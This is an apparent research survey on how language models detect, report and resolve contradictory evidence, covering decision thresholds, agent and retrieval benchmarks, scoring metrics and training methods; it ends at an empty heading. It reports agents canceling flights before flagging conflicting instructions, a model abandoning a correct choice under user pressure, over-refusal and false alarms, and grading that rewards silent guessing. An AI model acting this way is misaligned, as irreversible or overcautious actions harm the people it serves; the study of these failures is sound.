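A model can settle a contradiction and report it in the same answer. If one revenue sheet is audited and the other is a draft, the model can answer, "Revenue was $46 million, according to the audited accounts. A January draft gives $40 million." Readers get the better-supported figure first, with a reason for preferring it that they can check.

The earlier calculation can include this option. The penalty for a wrong answer is still 3, and a bare report is still worth 0.2. We assume that reading the extra sentence subtracts 0.05 and helps the reader catch half of the model's wrong answers. Catching one leaves the reader as well off as a bare report would.

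| Chance that the model is right | Settle silently | Settle and disclose | Report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 70% | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the model should report the conflict without settling it if its chance of being right is below about 69%, and settle it silently if that chance is above about 97%. In between, it should settle the conflict and disclose it. This middle range is wide because disclosure adds only a sentence and can prevent serious mistakes.

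The result depends heavily on how many mistakes readers catch. If they catch none, disclosure only adds to their reading, and the 80% threshold applies again. The user studies suggest that the share of mistakes readers catch varies a lot, so a model should keep each disclosure short and place it next to the answer it affects. It should also disclose only conflicts that could change what the reader does. A $12 difference in a $46 million total is rarely worth mentioning unless the reader is an auditor.

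This is stricter than the standard Cattan and colleagues use, which lets a model drop a false source without mentioning it. Their standard works well for the release date of a television season, but less well for a company's revenue, because the reader may pass the figure on to people who have seen the other sheet.

### When there is nobody to ask

Some models work as agents, carrying out tasks such as sending emails, moving money or canceling bookings. An agent may find a contradiction mid-task, when nobody is available to settle it. It can then pause instead of reporting the contradiction, and s is the value of waiting.

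If waiting is harmless, the thresholds stay roughly the same. If a deadline adds a penalty of 0.5 for waiting, s becomes −0.5, and with a penalty of 3 for a mistake the threshold falls from 80% to 62.5%. If an action can't be undone, the penalty for a mistake is larger, so the threshold is higher.

Current agents don't seem to make this adjustment. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could properly complete one task, but the other had a fault that should have made it stop or ask for help. The models declined in 63% of the faulty tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and in 62% of those that only asked for information.

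Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of fault. In one case, an agent had to confirm that a document was the approved 2024 version before writing a briefing from it. The file's data gave the year as 2024, but the official registry gave 2025. On average, the models handled both tasks correctly in 28% of the pairs with conflicting evidence, compared with 51% when the instruction lacked a necessary detail. All 17 models did worse on conflicting evidence.

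This supports the idea that models handle contradictions worse than gaps, though each kind of fault had fewer than 40 pairs. The comparison is also uneven, because an agent can spot a missing detail before it starts but finds conflicting evidence only while working. Late discovery probably isn't the whole explanation, since the average was 56% when a tool failed partway through a task, which interrupts the work in a way that a contradiction usually doesn't.

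The timing of a report matters because some actions can't be undone. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. They should have checked for contradictions before canceling, when they could have stopped with almost no harm.

An agent that can't ask anyone may still have a better option than deciding which source is right. Suppose it has to pay a bill today, and one document gives the amount as $4,000 and another as $4,600. If the supplier accepts part payments, the agent can pay $4,000 now and leave a note about the other $600. It is easy to pay the rest later if it turns out to be owed, but an overpayment may be hard to recover. The simple formula leaves out this difference because it weights every mistake equally.

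Yang and colleagues tested a more flexible approach, in which a model first chooses how to handle the conflict and then writes its response. It can commit to an answer, give different answers for different circumstances, ask a question, verify a fact, wait, or try something reversible. The instructions tell it to be no more cautious than the evidence requires, and more careful when a mistake would do more harm. All three models tested this way matched their advice to the strength of the evidence better than before, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses also left out more of the information needed for the decision.

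An agent that settles a conflict correctly also has to stick to its decision until it has a good reason to change it. In *KC-Bench* (2026), a database held a valid phone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, correctly rejected the old number at first but used it after a simulated user kept insisting. A user might know that the number works again, so the agent should be willing to reconsider. But repeating a request isn't evidence. The agent could have asked why the user thought the record was wrong before contacting anyone.

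## How can a test measure whether a model handles contradictions well?

A test has to compare a model's answer with all of the evidence, including the parts the answer leaves out. Two common kinds of score don't do this. An accuracy score compares the answer with a reference answer, so a model that ignores one of two revenue sheets gets full marks if it happens to use the right one. A faithfulness score checks whether the documents support the answer, and "$40 million" passes because one sheet gives that figure.

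FActScore, a faithfulness measure from 2023, splits a response into short factual claims and calculates the share that the source material supports. It treats all the documents as one source, so a claim counts as supported if any one document supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a response with six claims, each supported by at least one document. FActScore gives the response a perfect 1.0, although other documents contradict four of the claims.

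### Counting contradicted claims

ConflictScore keeps the documents separate:

1. A language model splits the response into claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document, and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
3. A program combines the labels into two measures.

ConflictScore-Count = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

ConflictScore-Ratio = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

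Lower is better for both the count and the ratio. In the example, the count is 4/6, or 0.67, and the ratio is 0.38. The ratio gives an even split more weight than a lone dissent. A claim with one document on each side adds 0.5 to the sum used to calculate the average, while a claim with nine documents for it and one against adds 0.1.

A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, which rewards careful wording. The search assistant Perplexity answered yes when asked whether everyone should get vaccinated, although two of the four documents it had found described exceptions. All four documents support at least part of a response that recommends vaccination for most people and names the exceptions, so neither measure counts against that response.

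The measures have several limitations. A response that never mentions the disputed fact has no conflicted claims, so it gets a perfect score. A claim that every document contradicts doesn't raise the count, because no document supports it, but it does raise the ratio. Both measures also give a rumor and an audited account equal weight.

A good report of a contradiction can score badly. Suppose an assistant writes, "One sheet gives $40 million. The other gives $46 million." If the grading model splits this into two claims about revenue, one sheet supports each claim and the other contradicts it, so both claims count as conflicted. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened when they asked three models to write short reports on 100 disputed topics. About half of the claims counted as conflicted, and detailed instructions to attribute claims and point out disagreements hardly changed that.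 The share fell from 0.513 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 0.539 to 0.558 for Qwen3-32B.

The labels themselves are fairly accurate. Liu and colleagues tested them on ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 claims with documents from five existing datasets.

| Grading model | Conflicts found | False alarms, all items | False alarms, disputed web topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 2% | 16% |
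| GPT-5.4 Mini | 90% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 5% | 29% |

The false-alarm rates in the third column are low mostly because the consistent items are easy. In four of the five datasets, a consistent item has one document that supports the claim and two random documents about something else, so there is little a grader could mistake for a contradiction. The last column covers real web pages about contested questions, where documents can differ without contradicting each other. That column has only 79 consistent items, but it is probably closer to what a model would face in practice.

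The warnings do seem to carry useful information. With ten search results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly answered 84.9% of a set of questions about common misconceptions. This rose to 89.0% when it was shown the conflicts found in its first answer and tried again, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to pay attention to the evidence. Three other models gained between 1 and 2.5 points from the warnings.

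### When giving both answers is right, and when it isn't

*WikiContradict* (2024), an earlier benchmark, graded the whole response instead of its separate claims. Hou, Pascale and colleagues checked 261 warnings of inconsistency that Wikipedia editors had attached to articles, found 130 valid, and wrote 253 questions about the contradictions. Two of the passages differ on whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse. Another contradiction takes some arithmetic to find, because one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania* and the other gives only the number of people aboard and the number who died.

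A response counted as correct only if it gave both answers, made clear that they conflicted, and didn't favor either. People graded five models on 48 of the questions. With no warning about contradictions, the best model, Llama-3-70B, was correct 10.4% of the time. A warning raised this to 43.8%. It was then correct on 60.0% of plain contradictions and 17.6% of those that required reasoning. GPT-4 improved only from 6.3% to 10.4%.

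When asked simply to find any contradictions, GPT-4 found and reasonably explained about 88% of them. But when Hou and colleagues edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 confirmed only 44% of the pairs as consistent and invented contradictions in the rest. A test with only real contradictions would have missed these errors.

Newer benchmarks score different parts of the task separately. ConfRAG, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, uses conflicting web pages. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfRAG as scoring how well a model groups the pages' answers, how many of those answers it covers, and how many of the reasons for them it covers. An assistant that listed both revenue figures but didn't mention that one came from a draft would score well on answers and badly on reasons.

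Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark from 3,602 medical questions, each with two to four research abstracts. They first had eight models classify the evidence. On average, the models identified 77% of the cases where the abstracts didn't answer the question, but only 51% of the real conflicts. The models labeled another 35% of the real conflicts as apparent, meaning that differences between the studies explained the disagreement. They therefore detected opposing findings in about 85% of the real conflicts, and their main difficulty was telling real conflicts from apparent ones.

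The models then had to answer the questions. For real conflicts, Zhang and colleagues wanted one main conclusion, with the opposing findings listed as limitations. For example, some rat studies found that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure, while others found that it inhibits renin. The expected main conclusion was that ANP inhibits renin. Even after the models were told what kind of conflict it was and how to respond, their conclusions matched the reviewers' in only 4% to 34% of cases. In 69% of the failures, the model hadn't chosen a main conclusion.

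The same response can therefore pass *WikiContradict* and fail this test. Zhang and colleagues defend their rule by saying they kept only conflicts in which one conclusion had clearly better support. But they accept that other readings can have some support. A model that declines to choose may be judging the evidence poorly or carefully. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes both conflicts that the evidence settles and conflicts that it doesn't, and grades them differently.

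### Military planning packets

Real work usually involves more than a question and two short passages. For *MA-Bench* (2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues wrote ten fictional military crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. The longest packet has about 243,000 characters. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures from different offices don't agree. The model has to write a mission analysis, the document in which a military staff sets out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan.

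There is no single correct mission analysis, so experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no requirements, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. Most describe something the analysis should contain and are worth 2, 5 or 9 points. The other 157 describe specific mistakes, each of which subtracts 5 or 9 points. In one packet, an intelligence summary attributes an action to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence. An analysis that presents this as confirmed fact loses 9 points.

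The final score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the most points a model could earn. Suppose a crisis had three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and a 9-point penalty for one possible mistake. A model that met the two larger requirements and avoided the mistake would score 14/16, or 0.88. One that met all three but made the mistake would score 7/16, or 0.44.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and had a score of 0.574. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58% for requirements stated in one document, 49% for those that combined several facts, and 33% for those that needed inference. At least 60% of the failures were omissions. The models also made about 27% of the listed mistakes, or roughly four per analysis. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest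 mistakes but ranked fifth on the overall score, so a single accuracy figure would not show its main strength.

The benchmark has no separate score for handling conflicting evidence, so it isn't clear how much of this concerns it. The 157 mistakes make up 12% of the items, but some concern other matters, such as breaking a limit on the mission. Other requirements may give credit for spotting figures that don't reconcile. A model could therefore score 62% while missing most of the contradictions, or while losing most of its points elsewhere. The benchmark would be much more useful here if it labeled the items that depend on a contradiction and reported scores on them separately.

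### One question, five versions

A better test would ask the same question about several versions of the same evidence, so that a change in the response must come from the change in the evidence. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) did this with 40 questions, using four versions of the evidence for each. The evidence was sufficient, sufficient but mixed with irrelevant passages, missing, or contradictory. For example, the documents in the sufficient version might say that the Sichuan earthquake happened in 2008, while in the contradictory version one might say 2008 and another 2010.

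The table shows results for two prompts. Both let the model answer, abstain or report a conflict, but the longer one also told it to classify the evidence first.

| Model and prompt | Abstained when evidence was missing | Reported the conflict | All four versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, short | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, longer | 20% | 90% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, short | 100% | 70% | 37.5% |
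| Llama 3.1 8B, longer | 90% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, short | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, longer | 100% | 95% | 87.5% |

The longer prompt made Qwen report conflicts that weren't there, including in most of the cases where the evidence was missing. This made Qwen seem slightly better at finding conflicts. Its accuracy on the answerable questions was 73.8% with both prompts, so measuring only that accuracy would have missed the change.

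A test needs to include resolvable conflicts and harmless differences, two situations that Deswal left out. Adding them and dropping the irrelevant passages would give the revenue question five versions.

| Version | What the two sheets contain | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Both give $46 million | $46 million |
| Missing | The 2025 cell is empty in both | Say that the figure is missing and ask for it |
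| Resolvable conflict | "Audited, March" gives $46 million, "Draft, January" gives $40 million | $46 million, with a mention of the draft |
| Irresolvable conflict | One gives $46 million, the other $40 million, with nothing to show which is right | Give both, say where they are, and ask which to use |
| Harmless difference | One gives 46 in millions, the other 46,000 in thousands | $46 million |

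The clean version has two sheets because, if only the conflicting files had a second sheet, a model could do well by treating any second sheet as a sign of conflict. The missing and conflicting versions also change the same fact, unlike those in the tax study, and neither fault usually stops a calculation.

Each response would get four separate marks:

- **Noticing:** does it report a conflict in the two versions that have one?
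- **Locating:** does it give both figures and say which sheet each came from?
- **Answering:** does it give the right figure, or ask when it should?
- **False alarms:** does it report a conflict in any of the other three versions?

Averaging the answering marks would be too generous. A model that ignored every fault could still be right on three of the five versions (clean, harmless and resolvable), for an average of 60%. It would never get all five right, so a test should also report how often a model does. This is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time on each version, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time.

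The conflicting claims should concern the same thing and period. The spreadsheet benchmark requires this, as does *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research assistants that face misleading documents. *DRNOISE* also requires the question to have a unique answer, but the irresolvable version must not have one. The second figure in that version also shouldn't be absurd, because a model could reasonably dismiss revenue of $46 trillion as a typing error.

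A model's score depends as much on the instructions as on the files. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 95% of the conflicts in *EviScope*, where the passages were short and "conflict" was one of the permitted responses. The near-zero scores on spreadsheets came from tests with long files and a prompt that didn't hint at conflicts. A good test would run every item twice, once as an ordinary task and once with a request to check the evidence first. The difference between the two results would show how many conflicts the model can find but reports only when asked.

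### Scoring false alarms

A model can find more conflicts just by reporting them more often. Tests of people have the same problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that counting only the errors they catch rewards suspicion. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and counting how often people wrongly change them.

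Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it to study when models decide to act, and give these formulas:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here, the hit rate is the share of conflicts that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of consistent items in which it reports a conflict. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 2% becomes −2.05. A model with higher sensitivity is better at telling conflicting evidence from consistent evidence. The criterion is positive when the model tends not to report conflicts and negative when it tends to report them.

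Suppose Model A flags 90% of conflicts and 60% of consistent items, while Model B flags 50% of conflicts and 2% of consistent items.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 0 − (−2.05) = 2.05 |
| Criterion | −0.77 | 1.03 |
| Warnings in 1,000 files, if 50 have a conflict | 615 | 44 |
| Share of those warnings that are right | 7% | 57% |

Model B has twice Model A's sensitivity, although Model A looks far better if the test includes only conflicts. If Model B reported conflicts more readily, until it also caught 90% of them, its false-alarm rate would rise to only about 22%, assuming the theory's bell curves fit. Model A would catch only about 15% of conflicts if it reported them less readily, so that its false-alarm rate matched Model B's 2%. In *WikiContradict*, GPT-4 found 88% of conflicts with a false-alarm rate of up to 56%, which gives a sensitivity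 of about 1.0, close to Model A's.

Model A, the less sensitive model, can still be the better choice for some jobs. In the 1,000 files, it catches 20 more conflicts than Model B and raises 551 more false alarms. It is worth using without adjustment if missing a conflict is at least 28 times as harmful as a false alarm. That might be true of drug doses, but probably not of sales reports. A test should therefore publish both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so that users can weigh the two kinds of error for their own work.

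Real models differ in this way too. Dong and colleagues report that, on a test of when to use a software tool, Gemma-2-9B had a balanced accuracy of 65% and Phi-3.5-mini had 64%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on cases that called for the tool and its accuracy on cases that didn't. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it most of the time, including many times when it shouldn't have. The two models would need opposite corrections, which can't be seen from their balanced accuracy alone.

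Recent models can also be too suspicious when their job is to find faults. In *MARQ* (2026), a study of software that checks engineering requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged a median of 83% of sound judgments about whether a requirement was necessary, and 100% of those about whether it was appropriate. Claude Opus 5 wrongly flagged a median of 44% for ambiguity. These faults aren't contradictions, but the results are a reason not to assume that a stronger model raises few false alarms.

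Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many consistent items. If a model raises two false alarms in 100 items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. For Model B, that would mean a sensitivity between about 1.5 and 2.9. Several hundred consistent items would narrow that range, and at least half of them should contain harmless differences, because clean files are too easy.

### Is handling contradictions a separate ability?

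A separate test is worthwhile only if it measures something that existing tests don't. To find out, researchers could run many models on the five versions and compare their accuracy on the clean version, abstention on the missing version, and sensitivity to conflicts. If accuracy and abstention predict sensitivity to conflicts almost perfectly, handling contradictions is probably part of a general skill. If models with similar accuracy and abstention differ widely on conflicts, handling contradictions is at least partly a separate skill.

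Larger models tend to do better at most things, so almost any two scores will rise together across models of different sizes. Dong and colleagues compared their measure of sensitivity with four other tests across 18 models, and it agreed with three of them even after the researchers removed the effect of model size. The same analysis would work for conflicts, but with only 18 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.78.

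A low correlation can also come from a noisy test. A test's reliability is how closely it agrees with itself, for example when researchers compare the scores on two halves of the items. It limits how strongly the test can correlate with anything else:

highest correlation to expect = √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If the abstention test has a reliability of 0.9 and the conflict test only 0.4, the highest correlation to expect between them is 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then suggest that the two tests measure nearly the same thing. If both tests had a reliability of 0.9, the limit would be 0.9, and a correlation of 0.55 would be good evidence that they measure different things.

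Even a reliable difference might reflect the kind of material instead of the ability to handle contradictions, because a model may be bad at spreadsheets in general. The test should therefore use at least two formats, such as spreadsheets and contracts. If handling contradictions is a distinct ability, conflict scores on spreadsheets should predict conflict scores on contracts better than they predict abstention scores on spreadsheets.

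Scores near zero can't show whether handling conflicts is a separate ability. On the spreadsheet benchmark by Shi and colleagues, the eight models averaged fewer than two points each on the conflict questions. Chance alone could easily give one model no points and another four. With so little real difference between the models, their conflict scores can't correlate strongly with anything, even if the ability isn't separate. The scores do show that the models failed at the task as set. To compare the models, researchers would need items on which the models score between perhaps 20% and 80%. They could get such items by using shorter files, more obvious conflicts or a mild warning.

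Scores near 100% cause the same problem. In the medical benchmark, six of the eight models responded properly to at least 95% of the questions with missing evidence, after they were told which kind of evidence they had. The same six responded properly to between 2% and 45% of the real conflicts, so handling missing evidence very well doesn't guarantee a good score on conflicts. But the six scored almost the same on missing evidence, so the results can't show whether small differences there would predict success on conflicts. The conflict score also required models to choose a side, which is a different skill from noticing that the sources disagree.

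### Mistakes by graders

Graders seem to make more mistakes on conflicts than on other items. Zhang and colleagues had a second model regrade 400 of the responses. For compatible, apparent and missing evidence, the two graders' pass rates for the models' behavior differed by no more than about four percentage points. For real conflicts, the pass rate was 10% with one grader and 19% with the other. Both rates are low, so the main finding stands, but changing the grader could almost double a model's score.

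In *WikiContradict*, Llama-3-70B marked 39.6% of Mistral-7B's responses as correct, while human graders marked 20.8% as correct. Mistral often gave both answers and then explained why one was wrong, and Llama gave it credit for mentioning both. For most other models, the human and automatic grades were close. An average across models would have hidden this gap, so researchers should compare the grades for each model separately.

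*MA-Bench* has a similar weakness in its penalties. Four military planners and the grading model judged some of the same items. On 22 judgments about the most serious mistakes, the planners' majority found the mistake in 9%, while the grading model found it in 45%. The wording may explain part of this gap, because "pass" meant that the mistake was present. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected 13 confusing items. But the planners also agreed with each other less on the items about serious mistakes than on the rest.

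When false alarms are rare, even a small rate of grading errors can distort a model's measured sensitivity. If a grader wrongly marks 3% of the responses that don't report a conflict as reporting one, Model B's false-alarm rate appears to be 5% instead of 2%, and its measured sensitivity falls from 2.05 to about 1.65.

The answer key can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their labels disagreed with the key, and judged the key to be wrong in 28 of them. In one item, the key labeled a document as supporting the claim that surfing would join the Olympics, although the passage listed baseball, karate, squash and other sports but not surfing.

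Deswal had the models enter their action, answer and sources in a form, and a program, rather than another model, compared the entries with the key. This is cheap and consistent, but the model can infer from a "conflict" option on the form that conflicts are possible. The ordinary-task run therefore still needs free-form answers. People should grade a sample of those answers, with extra responses from the conflict and harmless versions, because automatic graders are least reliable there.

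### Traces left by planted conflicts

Most tests create conflicts by editing documents, and the edits may leave clues. An inserted sentence might be shorter or blunter than the text around it. A model could then learn to spot edited text without comparing the facts, so it would do well on the test but badly on real contradictions. A model that detects that it is being tested might also be more careful than it would be in ordinary use.

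*ConflictRAG* (2026) warns of this risk in its own set of planted conflicts, and relies mainly on naturally occurring ones. Also, when people checked 100 of the planted items, only 91 had turned out as intended. If one planted conflict in ten isn't a real conflict, a perfect model would appear to miss 10% of them.

*FutureBench* (2026), which tests models with true, false and insufficient passages, reduces clues about which passage is which by making all three the same length and writing them in the style of a news report. Deswal required that a contradictory passage be grammatical, give the same type of answer as the original, and contain no words that hint at a conflict. Researchers should also edit the consistent versions, for instance by rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, so that signs of editing don't reveal which files contain a conflict.

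To check whether this worked, researchers could give a classifier only one of the two sheets or passages and have it predict whether it came from a conflicting item. No single sheet or passage contains a contradiction, so the classifier should do no better than chance. In a similar check by Dong and colleagues, a classifier that saw only the wording of their questions performed at chance on unfamiliar situations and tools.

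The test should still include some contradictions that nobody planted, such as those marked by Wikipedia editors. These take longer to collect. For *WikiContradict*, annotators spent about 30 minutes on each warning and rejected half of them. Models may also have seen the articles in training. But if a model finds most of the planted contradictions and few of the natural ones of similar difficulty, its score on the planted ones is probably too high.

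## Can training teach models to report contradictions?

Training can probably teach models to report contradictions, but most published methods train them to settle contradictions rather than report them. Training can teach a model to abstain when evidence is missing, and similar methods should work for contradictions if the examples and rewards cover them. It is harder to design a reward that a model can't get by warning about everything.

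### Why guessing pays

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards guessing. A guess has some chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing never scores worse on average. Of the ten popular tests they looked at, nine used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth used marks from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains false statements.

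They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*, and scoring it to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50% and 3 points at 75%. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above the target. This is the same as the earlier threshold for settling a contradiction when reporting it earns 0 points.

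Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument also applies to models that search for documents. The argument is stronger when two documents conflict, because the model then has only two likely answers. The table shows the average score for guessing; abstaining scores 0.

| What the model has to guess | Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday, with no evidence | 0.3% | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
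| Which of two equally credible sheets is right | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Which sheet is right, when one is somewhat more credible | 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

With no penalty, the model loses almost no points by abstaining on the birthday, but it loses half a point by abstaining on the two sheets. A penalty of 1 is enough to stop the birthday guess, but it still rewards silently picking the more credible sheet. A grading reform that stops models from inventing missing facts could therefore still let them choose between conflicting sources without reporting the conflict. This difference in incentives may also partly explain why models fail to report contradictions more often than gaps, although the experiments so far don't test it.

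Right-or-wrong grading also gives a model no extra credit for disclosing a conflict it has resolved. "Revenue was $46 million, but a January draft gives $40 million" earns the same point as "$46 million". If the grader rejects any response that contains a wrong figure, the first answer earns nothing, even though it is more useful.

### Do human preferences make it worse?

Companies also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. The reward model then scores the chatbot's responses during training.

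*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how reward models treat uncertainty by adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers. All the reward models in the study scored confident wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones, although a sensible reward model would do the reverse. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Adjusting the reward models greatly reduced this bias, so it isn't an unavoidable result of learning from preferences.

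This is only indirect evidence about reports of conflict. Raters might like a report that names two sheets and their figures much more than "I'm not entirely sure", because the report gives them something to check. But people tend to distrust sources that disagree, and they could also distrust an assistant that reports the disagreement.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) considers the argument that models trained on preferences are so decisive partly because users prefer decisive answers. It replies that a model can flag one date or one line of code without hedging the whole answer. That seems right, but the paper argues the point without measuring it. A direct test would show raters two responses to the same conflicting files, one that silently picks a figure and one that gives the same figure and mentions the conflicting one. Half the raters should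 also see the files, because raters who see only the responses can't tell that the silent one left something out.

### Prompts that warn of conflicts

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that its evidence may be faulty. On the spreadsheet benchmark, these warnings helped but weren't enough. Shi and colleagues conclude that models need to learn to check the evidence throughout a task, because no prompt can list every possible fault.

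Letting models abstain isn't enough either. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models pairs of conflicting claims with too little information to choose between them, and included "Can't be answered" as an option. Most of the models still chose a side more than half the time.

An instruction can also fail when a model has a plausible answer in memory. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to abstain if the documents didn't support an answer. The model answered only 7% to 17% of the unsupported questions in three sets that require combining several facts, but 99.6% of those in a set of trivia questions.

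Warnings can also make models too cautious. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini refuse 10% of the questions they could have answered. These are old models and the test had only 50 items, but Deswal's longer prompt caused a similar problem by making a small model report conflicts that weren't there. A warning is still worth using in work where missing a contradiction would have serious consequences, provided somebody also measures the false alarms.

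### One agent for each document

When a model reads all its documents at once, one well-supported answer can crowd out another. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, developed a method called MADAM-RAG to prevent this:

1. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, acting as a judge, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
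3. The first copies read the judge's explanation and can defend or change their answers.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, and stops early if no copy changes its answer.

Suppose the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998 for the player. The judge should keep the first two dates and reject the third.

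Wang and colleagues also built a test, RAMDocs, with 500 questions of this kind. The questions come with an average of 5.5 documents each, including some that are false or irrelevant. A response is correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones. The table compares MADAM-RAG with giving the model all the documents in one prompt. AmbigDocs, in the third column, has questions about different people or things with the same name.

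| Model | *FaithEval* conflicts | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The gains are large on *FaithEval* and small on RAMDocs, which mixes several kinds of conflict. The judge improves accuracy more than the debate does. On *FaithEval*, the judge raised Llama's accuracy by 19 points, and further rounds of discussion added about 5.

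With five or six documents, three rounds of the method take about 20 calls to the model instead of one. The method also wouldn't catch a contradiction inside a single file, such as the range hood ledger, unless the copy of the model that reads the file detects it.

A bigger problem is that the scoring rewards settling the conflict. *FaithEval* counts "conflict" as the right response to its conflict questions, but Wang and colleagues accept only the original answer, so a model that reported the conflict would fail. Their rule makes some sense for famous facts, which a model can often check against what it has learned. GPT-4o mini scored 31.0% on these questions without documents and 21.0% when it read the documents in one prompt. But the judge would have no such knowledge about an invented company's revenue.

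The first step could still be useful for reporting, because it lists what each document supports, and a program could show that list to the reader before any debate begins. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* similarly leaves the decision to a person. It notes that the earlier methods it reviews all have the model settle the conflict automatically.

### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the responses it should give. The main lesson from recent work is that these examples must cover every situation where the model should behave differently.

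Li and colleagues prepared three sets of documents for each question. The first supported the right answer, the second added misleading documents, and the third contained only the misleading ones. The model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the third. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3-8B on different combinations of these sets.

| What the model learned from | Right answers when documents supported one | Answered when no document supported the right answer |
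|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.9% | 100% |
| No training, but a prompt asking it to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Supporting documents, with and without misleading ones | 66.1% | 100% |
| Misleading documents only | 0% | 0% |
| All three sets | 66.1% | 0% |

Training on conflicts alone made the model much better at finding the right answer but didn't teach it to abstain, while training on abstention alone made it refuse every question. The untrained model probably scored so low because the grading required an exact match. Llama and Mistral models gave almost the same results when trained on conflicts alone and on all three sets.

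The examples that taught the model to refuse also needed documents on the same topic as the question. When Li and colleagues paired each question with misleading documents from a different question, the model still answered 66.6% of the unsupported questions. It had learned to refuse when the documents were obviously off topic, which is much easier than checking whether they support an answer.

If the training examples never include a certain situation, the model gets the same training score whatever it does there. Li and colleagues left out one such situation, a conflict that the documents can't settle. Their model learns to give the right answer and ignore the misleading document, which is silent resolution. Teaching it to report contradictions would take a fourth set of documents, with two equally supported answers and a target response that gives both. The responses for the second set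 should also mention the rejected document when the difference matters to the reader.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes training examples that come closer to this. Each example contains a judgment of each document, the type of conflict and then the final response, so the model is trained on the comparison as well as the answer. The training prompts range from 1,965 words of detailed rules to 40 words, to test whether the behavior lasts when the instructions are short.

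The weakness is the small number of examples involving false information. There are only 20 among the 943 training and validation records, and 37 in the test. A score of 50% on 37 questions would be compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 66%, so the test could detect only a very large improvement.

### Reinforcement learning

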